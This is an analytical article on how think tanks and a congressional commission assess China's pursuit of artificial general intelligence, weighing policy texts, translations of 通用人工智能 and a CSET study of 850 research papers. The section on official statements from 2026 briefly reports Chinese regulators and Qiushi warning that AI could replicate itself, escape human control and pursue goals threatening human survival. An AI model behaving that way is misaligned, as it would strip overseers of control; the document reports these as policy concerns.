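# Think Tank Assessments of China's Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Part in the US-China AI Race Debate

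## What is being assessed, and who does the assessing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Leading American AI companies openly say they want to build it. Think tanks, which research public policy and publish to influence it, now regularly assess whether China wants to build it too and how close it is to doing so. Their assessments are used in debates over whether the United States should sell chips to China, and whether it should race to build AGI first or negotiate instead.

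The assessments conflict on how central AGI is to Beijing's AI strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, states its conclusion in its title. About half a year later, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, not AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, takes a position between the two, that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is "not the North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, at least not yet.

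These writers had much the same public record to work from. They disagree partly about China itself and partly because they use the phrase "pursuing AGI" for several different things.

### Terms

The definition of "AGI" varies slightly from author to author. CNAS takes it to mean systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. This is looser than "most cognitive tasks", so a model could meet the first definition but not the second. Translators can render the Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it is not necessarily talking about AI that matches humans.

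A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model doesn't keep the label for long. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters (the numbers it acquires in training). Many of the top Chinese laboratories release their models this way, while most of the top American laboratories sell access to theirs and keep the parameters private.

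Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. American export controls aim to limit China's compute by restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country. The Biden administration introduced the central rules in October 2022 and 2023. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Several American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale. Chan accepts that these distillation campaigns are serious but doubts that they fully explain Chinese progress.

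### Intention, effort and capability

"China is pursuing AGI" can be a claim about intention (its leaders want AGI), effort (people in China are working on it) or capability (Chinese laboratories are able to build it). Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Chan's account of Chinese chipmaking shows that a government can intend to develop a capability long before it has one. In 2014 China announced that it meant to lead every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030, but the drive intensified only after American restrictions began to take effect, initially under the first Trump administration and then in 2022. The effort is now enormous, but it still has not given China the ability to print the finest chips efficiently. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine needed to do so, with practical use probably years away. By contrast,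 if Chan is right about policymakers, Chinese laboratories have brought their AI models within several months of the American frontier under a government that never made AGI its goal.

Claims about China's intentions, effort and capability need different kinds of evidence. Plans and speeches are relevant to intentions; budgets, institutes and published research to effort; and model tests and chip counts to capability. Evidence of intentions can't substitute for evidence of capability, or the reverse, so a strong test score is not evidence that the Politburo wants AGI.

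Assessments also differ on whether company leaders' statements about AGI reveal the state's intentions. Wu Yongming, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) as the ultimate goal. Jamestown Foundation offers the remark as a sign of how the Party-state now views AGI. Chan acknowledges that Alibaba and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, talk about AGI, but treats this as a fact about those companies. The remark alone cannot settle which reading is better, since a Chinese executive may say such things to echo the state, to court investors or because he believes them. It is also weak evidence of effort. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

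### The main assessors

Much of the English-language debate relies on translations of Chinese policy texts, many of them by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University set up in Washington in 2019 with foundation money. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), for example, translates the official report of Xi Jinping's most closely read remarks on AI. CSET also analyses data on research, talent and investment.

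Jamestown, also in Washington, works directly from Chinese-language sources and publishes the periodical *China Brief*. Its strength is detail well below the national level. The AGI article covers the term's use in a competition in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 enterprises and another in Anhui with over 300 project teams, which a reader of central documents alone would not find. MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, tends to treat AI as part of China's wider economy and economic planning.

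RAND is a much older American research institute with a long record of work for the US military. Its work ranges from technical studies of AI to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a guide to the fixed phrases Party officials use to signal to one another. CNAS concentrates on defence and national security and often uses scenarios. *Superpowers and AGI*, for example, is set in a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, so it can't be cited as a forecast of whether AGI will arrive.

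Brookings covers public policy in general, so its contribution here depends heavily on individual scholars. Chan, for example, testified at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" and spent much of the testimony on Chinese efficiency, adoption and robotics.

Concordia AI differs from the other assessors in being a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, not a Washington-style think tank. Its staff follow Chinese discussion of AI risk closely, and this shows in what they noticed about Xi's April 2025 remarks. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments published by a Stanford project, gathered specialists' responses to the official report of those remarks. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed to the full paragraph on safety and the word "unprecedented", which China's leadership had not used of AI risks before. Helen Toner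 of CSET was struck that the report did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. Both observations are correct, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a rather different impression of Xi's position.

### The commission that Congress created

News stories often mention the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission alongside these institutes, but it is a congressional commission. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Mike Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch.

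Unlike a think tank, which chooses its own subjects, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has its subjects set by statute. The commission's *Charter* reproduces the statute, which requires a report by 1 December each year on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China, in public and classified versions, with recommendations for Congress or the President. The commission can hold hearings, take sworn testimony, and ask the Pentagon and the CIA for information, and its members hold security clearances. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the two party leaders in the Senate each select three of the twelve members, so neither party controls the appointments.

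All this gives the commission better access than any private institute has and a more direct line to legislators, but no power, since Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. Some of what the commissioners know is secret, so the public text may not show everything behind a judgment. The commission is also legally required to look for security implications, so its reports naturally focus on them.

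The commission's 2026 report is typical. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage, the commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the gap in available computing power remains significant, mainly because of export restrictions. These findings concern effort and capability, and neither shows that Beijing has chosen AGI as a goal.

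### How much a Chinese policy text binds officials

Claims about intention rest mostly on documents, and Chinese official documents differ in rank. Beijing's 2012 *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions* list fifteen types and the use of each. The Chinese text is available from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), another American body. A "decision" sets policy on important matters and arranges how to carry it out. A "notice" can pass down things that lower bodies must carry out. An "opinion" gives views on an important problem and ways of handling it.

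The **five-year plan** sits above the rest. The current one, for 2026–2030, is about 80,000 characters long, and every ministry, province and city writes its own plan to fit it. In *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, a commentary for MERICS, Hofman (2026) explains that the plan has force because its main indicators help shape the targets on which officials' promotion depends. But there are only 21 of these indicators, down from 33 two plans earlier, and fewer than 40 percent are binding. According to the newsletter China Policy, officials answer strictly for the binding indicators and leave the "indicative" ones largely to the market.

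So a word can be everywhere in the plan and still put little pressure on anyone. "Artificial intelligence" came top in Hofman's count of the plan's main policy terms, which is good evidence of priority. It is weaker evidence of obligation. Xi has spoken several times about total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its resources, and it still has no place in the table of main indicators. (The plan's formal title calls it an "outline", which misleads people. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) points out that Beijing uses that word for the longest and most authoritative version.)

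The "AI+" document that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 features in nearly every recent argument about Chinese AI strategy. It is an opinion, which gives direction but leaves officials room in how to follow it. Two climate documents from April 2026 show how opinions differ from binding measures. In *Q&A* (2026), written for the news site Carbon Brief, Anika Patel describes "guiding opinions" on fossil fuels that were not strictly binding but carried great authority because the central offices of both the Party and the government had issued them. A day later the leadership published a binding set of measures, with 14 indicators for grading provinces and an "unsatisfactory" mark for any province that misses one of the five main ones. Analysts looking for a hard commitment to AGI would want to find a document like these binding measures.

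**Ministry or city measure.** A ministry has less reach than foreigners tend to assume. Under the 2012 regulations, it may write to the matching departments in the provinces, but it may not give orders to a provincial government on its own authority. Where several ministries share a subject, they have to agree before any of them issues instructions. A city's measures apply only in that city. Beijing's municipal government promised in May 2023 to pool compute and explore "new paths toward AGI". This is direct evidence of what one rich and politically central city was prepared to support, but at best indirect evidence of what the national leadership had decided.

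Local documents still matter because the centre often leaves the details to localities. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as politically centralized yet administratively decentralized. It presents a dataset of central directives labelled by the kind of instruction each one gives. The annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so trained readers can classify the wording of a directive consistently. The labels don't measure how hard a given mayor works to carry it out.

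A **Politburo study session** is a meeting at which an expert lectures the members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group of about two dozen people. It is separate from the Politburo's ordinary meetings, which usually take place about once a month to discuss proposals and progress, according to *High Politics in China* (2026) from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Study sessions are staged. One lecturer spent more than three months preparing, and there can be three dress rehearsals, according to an anonymous author in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The leader uses the sessions to settle and broadcast a view, and seldom to launch a policy. Outsiders get only a summary of the closing remarks. Officials don't have to act on a study session, but its language can appear later in documents that do give instructions. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019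 session in its guiding opinions on blockchain.

**Leader's speech.** Speeches are not among the fifteen document types either, but The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), drawing on the work of former CIA analyst Alice Miller, counts those of top leaders as highly authoritative. Their force is political. According to RAND, leaders announce a fixed phrase, a *tifa*, and officials repeat it word for word, so a missing or altered phrase can be a sign of dispute. This is why analysts argue over single words in Xi's remarks on AI. Paraphrase also needs care, because an English summary that replaces a broader Chinese expression with "AGI" loses the wording that analysts need as evidence.

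*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, publishes articles by leaders, ministers and provincial chiefs on how to understand the official line. In their introduction to an article there by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, translators at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, call the journal highly authoritative and a useful early guide to where policy is going. Its articles are not binding, but they are useful to analysts because a change in the Party's thinking about AGI might appear there before it reached an official plan or opinion.

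## Do China's official plans make AGI a goal?

The Chinese leadership has used the term 通用人工智能 in only a few national texts: the AI development plan of 2017, the official report of a Politburo meeting in April 2023 and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The official report of Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks on AI does not contain it. Neither do the AI+ opinions of August 2025, according to Chan's February 2026 newsletter post, *Does China care about AGI?* Cities and provinces have used the term more freely. Whether this makes AGI a national goal depends on what the term means and what officials are required to do about it.

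### A phrase in the 2017 plan

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. One of the plan's many research topics is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". The translators of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) chose "data-driven common AI data models and theories". (Their second "data" looks like a slip, since 数学 means mathematics.)

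The Chinese can be read both ways because 通用 ("general" or "common") can modify either 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) or 数学模型 (mathematical models). In the first reading, the topic is the mathematics of general AI. In the second, which is roughly how the DigiChina translators took it, the topic is AI models that work across many applications.

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the phrase. In a Jamestown Foundation article on AGI, Matthew Johnson (2025) cites it as evidence that general intelligence was already a "core research target and policy horizon". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that Chinese authors use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. If they are right, the State Council announced research towards AGI in 2017. Chan, by contrast, says the plan mentions the subject "once in passing".

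The phrase's position in the plan supports Chan. In DigiChina's translation, it is the last item under "big data intelligence theory", one of eight fields in a box of basic theories. The plan's strategic objectives are elsewhere. Those for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. AGI is not among the objectives for 2020, 2025 or 2030, where one would look for a goal that officials had to meet.

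Johnson also quotes the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). This is poor evidence of an interest in AGI. In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to handle data it was not trained on, and even a program that only recognises faces needs it.

Other passages in the plan support Johnson's side better. The State Council wanted combined human-machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. These are human-level ambitions, though the plan doesn't call them AGI. But they take up only a few lines in a very long list that includes driverless trains and virtual reality, so they are evidence that Beijing would support such research, not that it had made AGI its goal.

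### Does 通用人工智能 mean AGI?

The term's history supports Hannas and Chang's view that 通用人工智能 means AGI. They told Kuo that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order ("general artificial intelligence") but worried that people would misconstrue the acronym GAI. Hannas and Chang add that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and often found "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

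The brackets are good evidence of what the writers who use them mean. They don't settle what an official means by the term without them, and none of the government phrases that Chan and Johnson quote has such a bracket. CSET is also inconsistent on this. One of its translators translated the term as "general purpose AI" in an essay by Song-Chun Zhu, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, and added a note explaining that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. Zhu doesn't fit that generalization well, because he directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose task, according to the Jamestown Foundation, is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

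Both camps can find support in the April 2023 Politburo mention. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, followed it with an article headed 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Attach importance to developing general AI"). Chan points out that the newspaper contrasted general AI with 专用人工智能, "specialized AI", which can only do specific tasks. On this reading, the Politburo was interested only in general-purpose AI. But in the same passage the newspaper gave "strong AI" (强人工智能) as another name for general AI, and described it as able to draw inferences 像人一样, "like a human". That description is close to AGI, but the example in the same paragraph, a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, falls well short of it.

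Beijing's city government issued its measures the following month, titled 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施. Chan translates 通用人工智能 in this title as "General-Purpose AI" and finds that the measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, with the usual support for compute, data, models and applications. That describes most of the measures, but it doesn't fit the line 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", which concerns brain-inspired systems and embodied ones (AI that acts through a robot or other body). General-purpose chatbots already existed in May 2023, which suggests that the new paths were meant to lead to something beyond them.

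By contrast, when the industry ministry met in June 2025 to discuss AI in manufacturing, it told its units to plan for 通用大模型和行业专用大模型, "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here 通用 means general-purpose, because the ministry contrasts it with "industry-specific". The human-level sense also appears in state media. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes AGI as a tool that "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence". Zeng is a scientist, though, and the newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

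Neither "AGI" nor "general-purpose AI" correctly translates 通用人工智能 in all of these passages. Wang coined the term to mean AGI and many Chinese writers use it that way, so "general-purpose AI" is not a safe default. The surrounding words are a better guide than a fixed rule. A contrast with 专用 ("special-purpose") suggests general-purpose AI, while references to human abilities or to paths not yet found suggest AGI.

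### Xi's study session and the AI+ opinions

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" (战略性技术) leading a new technological revolution, and that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). He called for advances in basic theory, methods and tools, and for AI hardware and software under China's own control.

Johnson takes this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, reasoning that Xi spoke of "new generation AI" (新一代人工智能), that this official category had included general intelligence since 2017, and that DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that a Chinese company could get near the frontier. The second point depends on how one reads the research list in the 2017 plan. Xi may have had AGI in mind, but his published remarks did not include the term for it that the Politburo had used two years earlier, and they gave officials no phrase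 about AGI to repeat.

The AI+ opinions use grander language. In them, the State Council expects AI to "drive a revolutionary leap in productive forces" (促进生产力革命性跃迁) and to bring about an "intelligent economy" (智能经济) and an "intelligent society" (智能社会), with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Chinese planners have written about earlier technologies in this way, although the language could also describe a world with AGI. Chan compares AI+ with the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, which aimed to spread the internet through industry and public services, and with older campaigns for "informatization" and "digitization".

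### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

The plan for 2026–2030 contains the clearest national statement on AGI so far. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, translates it as a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, translates it as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The second translation implies that AGI has not yet been achieved, while the first could also describe further development of a technology that already exists.

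Trivium calls the line the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. That claim is defensible if the 2017 plan does not count as referring to AGI. The 2017 plan contains the same six characters, but only to describe some models and theories that researchers should study, while the 2026 line uses them for what China is to develop. Anyone who thinks the term always means AGI has to date the first reference to 2017. The other possible precedents are easier to rule out. The Politburo's mention was in the report of a meeting, Beijing's measures applied to one city, and Xi and the State Council did not use the term in 2025. Concordia AI makes a more careful claim, that this is the term's first appearance in such a document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023.

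Concordia AI also warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of the English one. The rest of the plan gives some reason to think that it does here. The drafters separately call for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in parallel, so they had a term for general-purpose models and chose a different one for the line on AGI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Chinese plans often use overlapping terms.

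The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and several other technologies, but for AGI it uses the much less ambitious verb "explore". Trivium China infers that Beijing is not convinced that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China finds no near-term timeline in the wording and no confidence in any one approach. It adds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is mostly about putting AI to productive use. AGI thus entered the plan just as the emphasis moved towards applications. "Artificial intelligence" ranked first in Hofman's count of policy terms for MERICS, but the plan gives AGI only a short line.

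The line could still have effects, because an official who wants money for AGI research can now quote it. It also makes part of Chan's case out of date. In February 2026 he could point to a single passing phrase in the national plans, but the line added a mild instruction a month later.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. Chan replies that Beijing makes no effort to hide the term "AGI". A state-run institute under the industry ministry discussed AGI openly in a report in January 2026. State-backed laboratories in Beijing and Chongqing have "general AI" in their names, and the government lets company founders talk about AGI freely. These examples are persuasive evidence that Beijing isn't hiding the term, but a government could allow the term and still conceal a project. Evidence about whether it was doing so would have to come from chips, data centres and money.

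### Official statements from July to November 2026

Xi made his first appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes his speech there as his most substantive on AI so far. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. He also endorsed 开源开放, "open source and openness", which newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* reported as support for open-source models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues in its *AI Under Heaven—01* that the slogan comes from the 2017 plan and has a broader meaning. In DigiChina's translation of that plan, "Open-Source and Open" is one of four basic principles, and it covers joint research by companies and universities as well as exchanges between military and civilian science. English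 readers can misread slogans about general AI for the same reason.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk thinks the speech makes most sense if Chinese officials see AI as a normal technology, like the internet, which a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping it secure. Chan makes much the same point by comparing AI to electricity and computers. This view explains the development plans well but the safety documents less well, since they warn of dangers that governments don't usually associate with electricity. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace regulator warned in 2025 of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" after which AI might replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. The regulator's September 2026 update added that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times'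 *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chan had argued that Chinese policy documents don't discuss an explosive take-off in the near future. He is not exactly wrong, because the regulator gave no date, but the idea was already in an official text when he wrote.

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, carried the warning too. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes the journal's article on 智能爆发, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The translation is again debatable, since some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. About a year and a half earlier, the same journal had described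 AGI as a tool, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*.

The new article may be an early sign of a change in the Party's thinking, although some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Even if it does signal a change, it is a warning about an intelligence explosion. Someone who gives that warning presumably thinks an explosion is possible, which many Chinese texts have not conceded, but may not want to cause one. The article does not call for slowing down either.

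Officials also talk about rivalry over AI without mentioning AGI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks that Mint summarized as calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In the Chinese wording reported by the Hong Kong news site HK01 in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*, AI is 全球科技競爭的主戰場, "the main battleground of global technological competition", and a new track for strategic contest among great powers, which obviously include the United States. Chen was writing about a contest over AI as a whole, and none of the six risks in HK01's summary is about another country reaching AGI first.

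When ministries have to define advanced AI in law, they prefer measurable criteria. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* details the export controls on Chinese technology that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October. A frontier model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, had used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard. None of these criteria tests for AGI. The controls could discourage open models, which Chan would count as a sign of a race, but that depends on how freely the ministries would grant licences. A week after the ministries' proposal, the State Council issued opinions on keeping AI+ "employment-friendly". Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the opinions call for provinces to put AI first into dangerous or short-staffed jobs and to assess the risk to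 employment before approving AI projects that are likely to cause major job losses. These concerns suggest that the government expects AI to spread quickly, but they don't show whether it expects AGI.

### The Jamestown case for AGI as a national priority

Johnson's October 2025 analysis is still the fullest argument that Beijing has made AGI a goal. Johnson traces the goal to the 2017 plan, which brought general intelligence into official policy. In Johnson's account, Xi gave the plan political weight in 2018 by urging scientists into the 无人区, the "uncharted zones" of AI, and local governments turned the ambition into programmes from 2020 on, starting with BIGAI. Xi renewed the ambition in April 2025, and the AI+ opinions tied it to national targets that August. Johnson concludes that AGI is now a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners.

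Johnson's account of the early years in the Jamestown Foundation article contradicts itself. He quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name. The later statement is mistaken, since Chan quotes the same phrase from the plan and the DigiChina translation has a matching item in the same place. The error matters because Johnson's thesis is that AGI moved from an implicit horizon to an explicit policy goal. In national texts, the term has instead appeared intermittently. It appeared in 2017, was missing from Xi's 2018 remarks by Johnson's own account, returned in 2023 and was missing again in 2025. The article also omits the Politburo's mention of AGI in April 2023, which was the best central evidence then available for its case.

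The trend is clearer among research institutes and local governments. The software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice on AGI innovation that covered embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These are real commitments of effort, but they do not show whether local governments were carrying out a central decision on AGI or using a fashionable label for their AI budgets.

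Johnson's Jamestown Foundation article is weakest on AI+. It quotes passages from the AI+ opinions on intelligent agents, scientific foundation models, "AI-native enterprises" (智能原生企业) and "human–machine symbiosis" in social governance (社会治理人机共生新图景). None of the quoted phrases contains 通用人工智能 (AGI), which is consistent with Chan's finding that the opinions never refer to AGI directly. "AGI-linked targets", "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI" are Johnson's own terms. A reader who skips the Chinese could easily think that the State Council had set a deadline for AGI, when the quoted phrases are about building and using agents and large models. These could be seen as steps toward AGI, but by that standard almost any policy in favour of better AI would be an AGI policy, and calling AI+ one would mean little.

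Johnson has much stronger evidence for arguing that Beijing pursues both frontier research and adoption. In 2017 the State Council already wanted research breakthroughs, product applications and industrial growth to advance together. In June 2025 the industry ministry planned general and industry-specific models side by side. The AI+ opinions include large models for science as well as AI for factories, and the Five-Year Plan includes both better training methods and the use of AI across the economy. These texts don't support the view of many Western commentators that an emphasis on applications shows China has little interest in the frontier. Research and adoption can also help each other, since widespread use brings in revenue and political support for research, and better models are more valuable to the factories that use them.

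This argument doesn't depend on how 通用人工智能 is translated, so it holds up better than the rest of the article. It also shows that a government that rarely mentions AGI may still be unwilling to trail in the most capable models, contrary to what readers might infer from Chan's work. But it doesn't show that a government that wants the best general models also wants AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A government that had no settled view on human-level AI but strongly wanted to lead in an important technology would have had good reason to write nearly all of the same documents.

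## What can scientific papers show about Chinese work on AGI?

Published research is evidence of effort, whatever the official plans call for. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have used scientific papers since 2020 to argue that Chinese work towards AGI is real. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China. (Open-source intelligence is analysis of publicly available information and has nothing to do with open-weight models.)

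The fullest example of their method is CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), which they wrote with the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou. Chinese scientists had said publicly that they were pursuing general AI. To find out whether they were also doing the research, the team collected papers from 2018 to 2022, the five years after the State Council's AI plan.

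### How the team chose its papers

The method has eight steps:

1. Draw up Chinese and English search terms that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and through collections of academic journals.
3. Have experts discard papers whose content does not fit.
4. Use details of the remaining papers, such as authors, laboratories and funding codes, to search again.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
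6. Have experts assess the content and quality of the papers.
7. Identify the main researchers and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

The search terms came from twelve categories of research the team considered relevant to AGI. Some are abilities that people have and machines lacked: awareness (including empathy and moral reasoning), memory of past events, and "sensemaking", which covers reasoning, intuition and common sense. Perception mostly concerns vision, and pattern recognition learning covers ways of learning, such as from only a few examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, shares a category with imagination and planning. Affective computing deals with emotions. Brain-inspired AI borrows from neuroscience, while hardware includes chips that imitate neurons. Embodiment covers robotics and navigation, through which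 an AI can learn from its surroundings. The other two are applications with a person in the loop, such as brain-computer interfaces, and generative AI, which includes large language models. The team noted that generative AI was not a specific focus.

The first searches returned about 500 documents. After removing pure neuroscience, the team scored the remaining papers to decide whose authors to look up for further work. A paper earned 2 points if the team's subject expert judged it significant. It earned 1 point each for a journal in the top half of the rankings, national-level funding, citations in the top half, and downloads in the top half. The team adjusted citations and downloads for the year of publication. A paper needed 3 points to pass.

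A hypothetical 2021 paper describes a robot that remembers where it has left things. The expert likes it (2 points) and the National Natural Science Foundation of China paid for it (1 point), but it appeared in a minor journal and few people have cited or downloaded it. It scores 3, so the team searches for its authors' other papers. If a city had paid for the research instead, the paper would score 2 and fail. A paper the expert disliked could still pass by meeting three of the other four conditions.

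So the rule favours prominent, nationally funded work. This is a sensible way to save time, but a strange filter for a team that worries about missing a breakthrough in an obscure provincial laboratory. The harm is limited because papers with low scores stayed in the collection, although nobody followed up their authors.

The team found about 130 more papers by following up authors. It then searched by funding code and journal classification, through the websites of AI institutes, and under the names of leading scientists from its earlier research. After several rounds of pruning, it had 850 papers.

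### What the 850 papers can support

The papers had more than 2,000 authors. The team recorded only three or four per paper, usually the first author, any corresponding authors and the last author, who is often the senior one. This gave about 1,760 Chinese names, 245 of them on two or more papers and 32 on five or more. These figures are approximate because many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. The team could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to Chinese characters.

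The authors gave affiliations with 370 Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones. These were the nine most productive:

| Institution | Papers | Share of the 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 | 18% |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 | 18% |
| Tsinghua University | 139 | 16% |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 | 12% |
| Zhejiang University | 61 | 7% |
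| Suzhou University | 45 | 5% |
| Nanjing University | 41 | 5% |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | 40 | 5% |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | 39 | 5% |

CSET's team concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The collection does show that Chinese scientists, including well-known ones at leading institutions, publish in all twelve categories. It is therefore good evidence that Chinese AI research goes beyond applications.

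The collection of 850 papers can't show what share of Chinese AI research is related to AGI. The team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other routine uses, and says the collection isn't meant to represent Chinese AI research as a whole. A larger collection wouldn't have helped, because its size depends on how long the team searched and which papers it counted as relevant. The papers also can't show whether the research succeeded. Nobody tested the systems they describe, and the judgment that the work has "exploratory depth" is the team's own.

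A bigger problem is that the team didn't compare China with other countries. Vision, reinforcement learning and learning from few examples are ordinary subjects in machine learning, and any country with a large AI research community would probably have papers in all twelve categories. The same search for the United States, Britain or Germany would have shown whether China's pattern was unusual. The team listed a comparison with global efforts among useful next steps. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, had earlier reported that 352 of the 561 Chinese papers they examined fitted their categories for research linking AI and the brain, but those categories were different, so the two totals don't measure growth.

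It is also unclear how many of the researchers behind the 850 papers had AGI in mind. The team counted research as "brain-inspired" if it tried to reproduce a human cognitive skill in software, even if the researchers took nothing from biology. By this standard, a paper on improving an image classifier can be included in a collection of AGI research. The team put only 61 papers, about 7 percent, in a separate group that discussed AGI itself without working on a particular problem. Others may well mention AGI as a goal, but the team didn't count them. A search for work on brain-computer interfaces found 4,078 Chinese papers, of which only a few had a specific AGI focus.

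The meaning of "general AI" also changed during the programme. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" as too closely tied to human intelligence. They preferred "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that works autonomously in new situations and might be less capable than people. They read the Chinese term in the same loose way, although Hannas and Chang later told Kuo that it was interchangeable with "AGI". By January 2025 the team was writing about AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. Papers that show work on the first goal do not necessarily show work on the second.

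Outsiders can inspect the team's spreadsheet and the 850 papers, but they can't repeat the selection. The team acknowledges that it rested on expert opinion that "cannot be reproduced externally". A second expert could read the same search results and choose a noticeably different set of papers. The team could have measured this variation by having two experts sort a sample independently and reporting how often they agreed.

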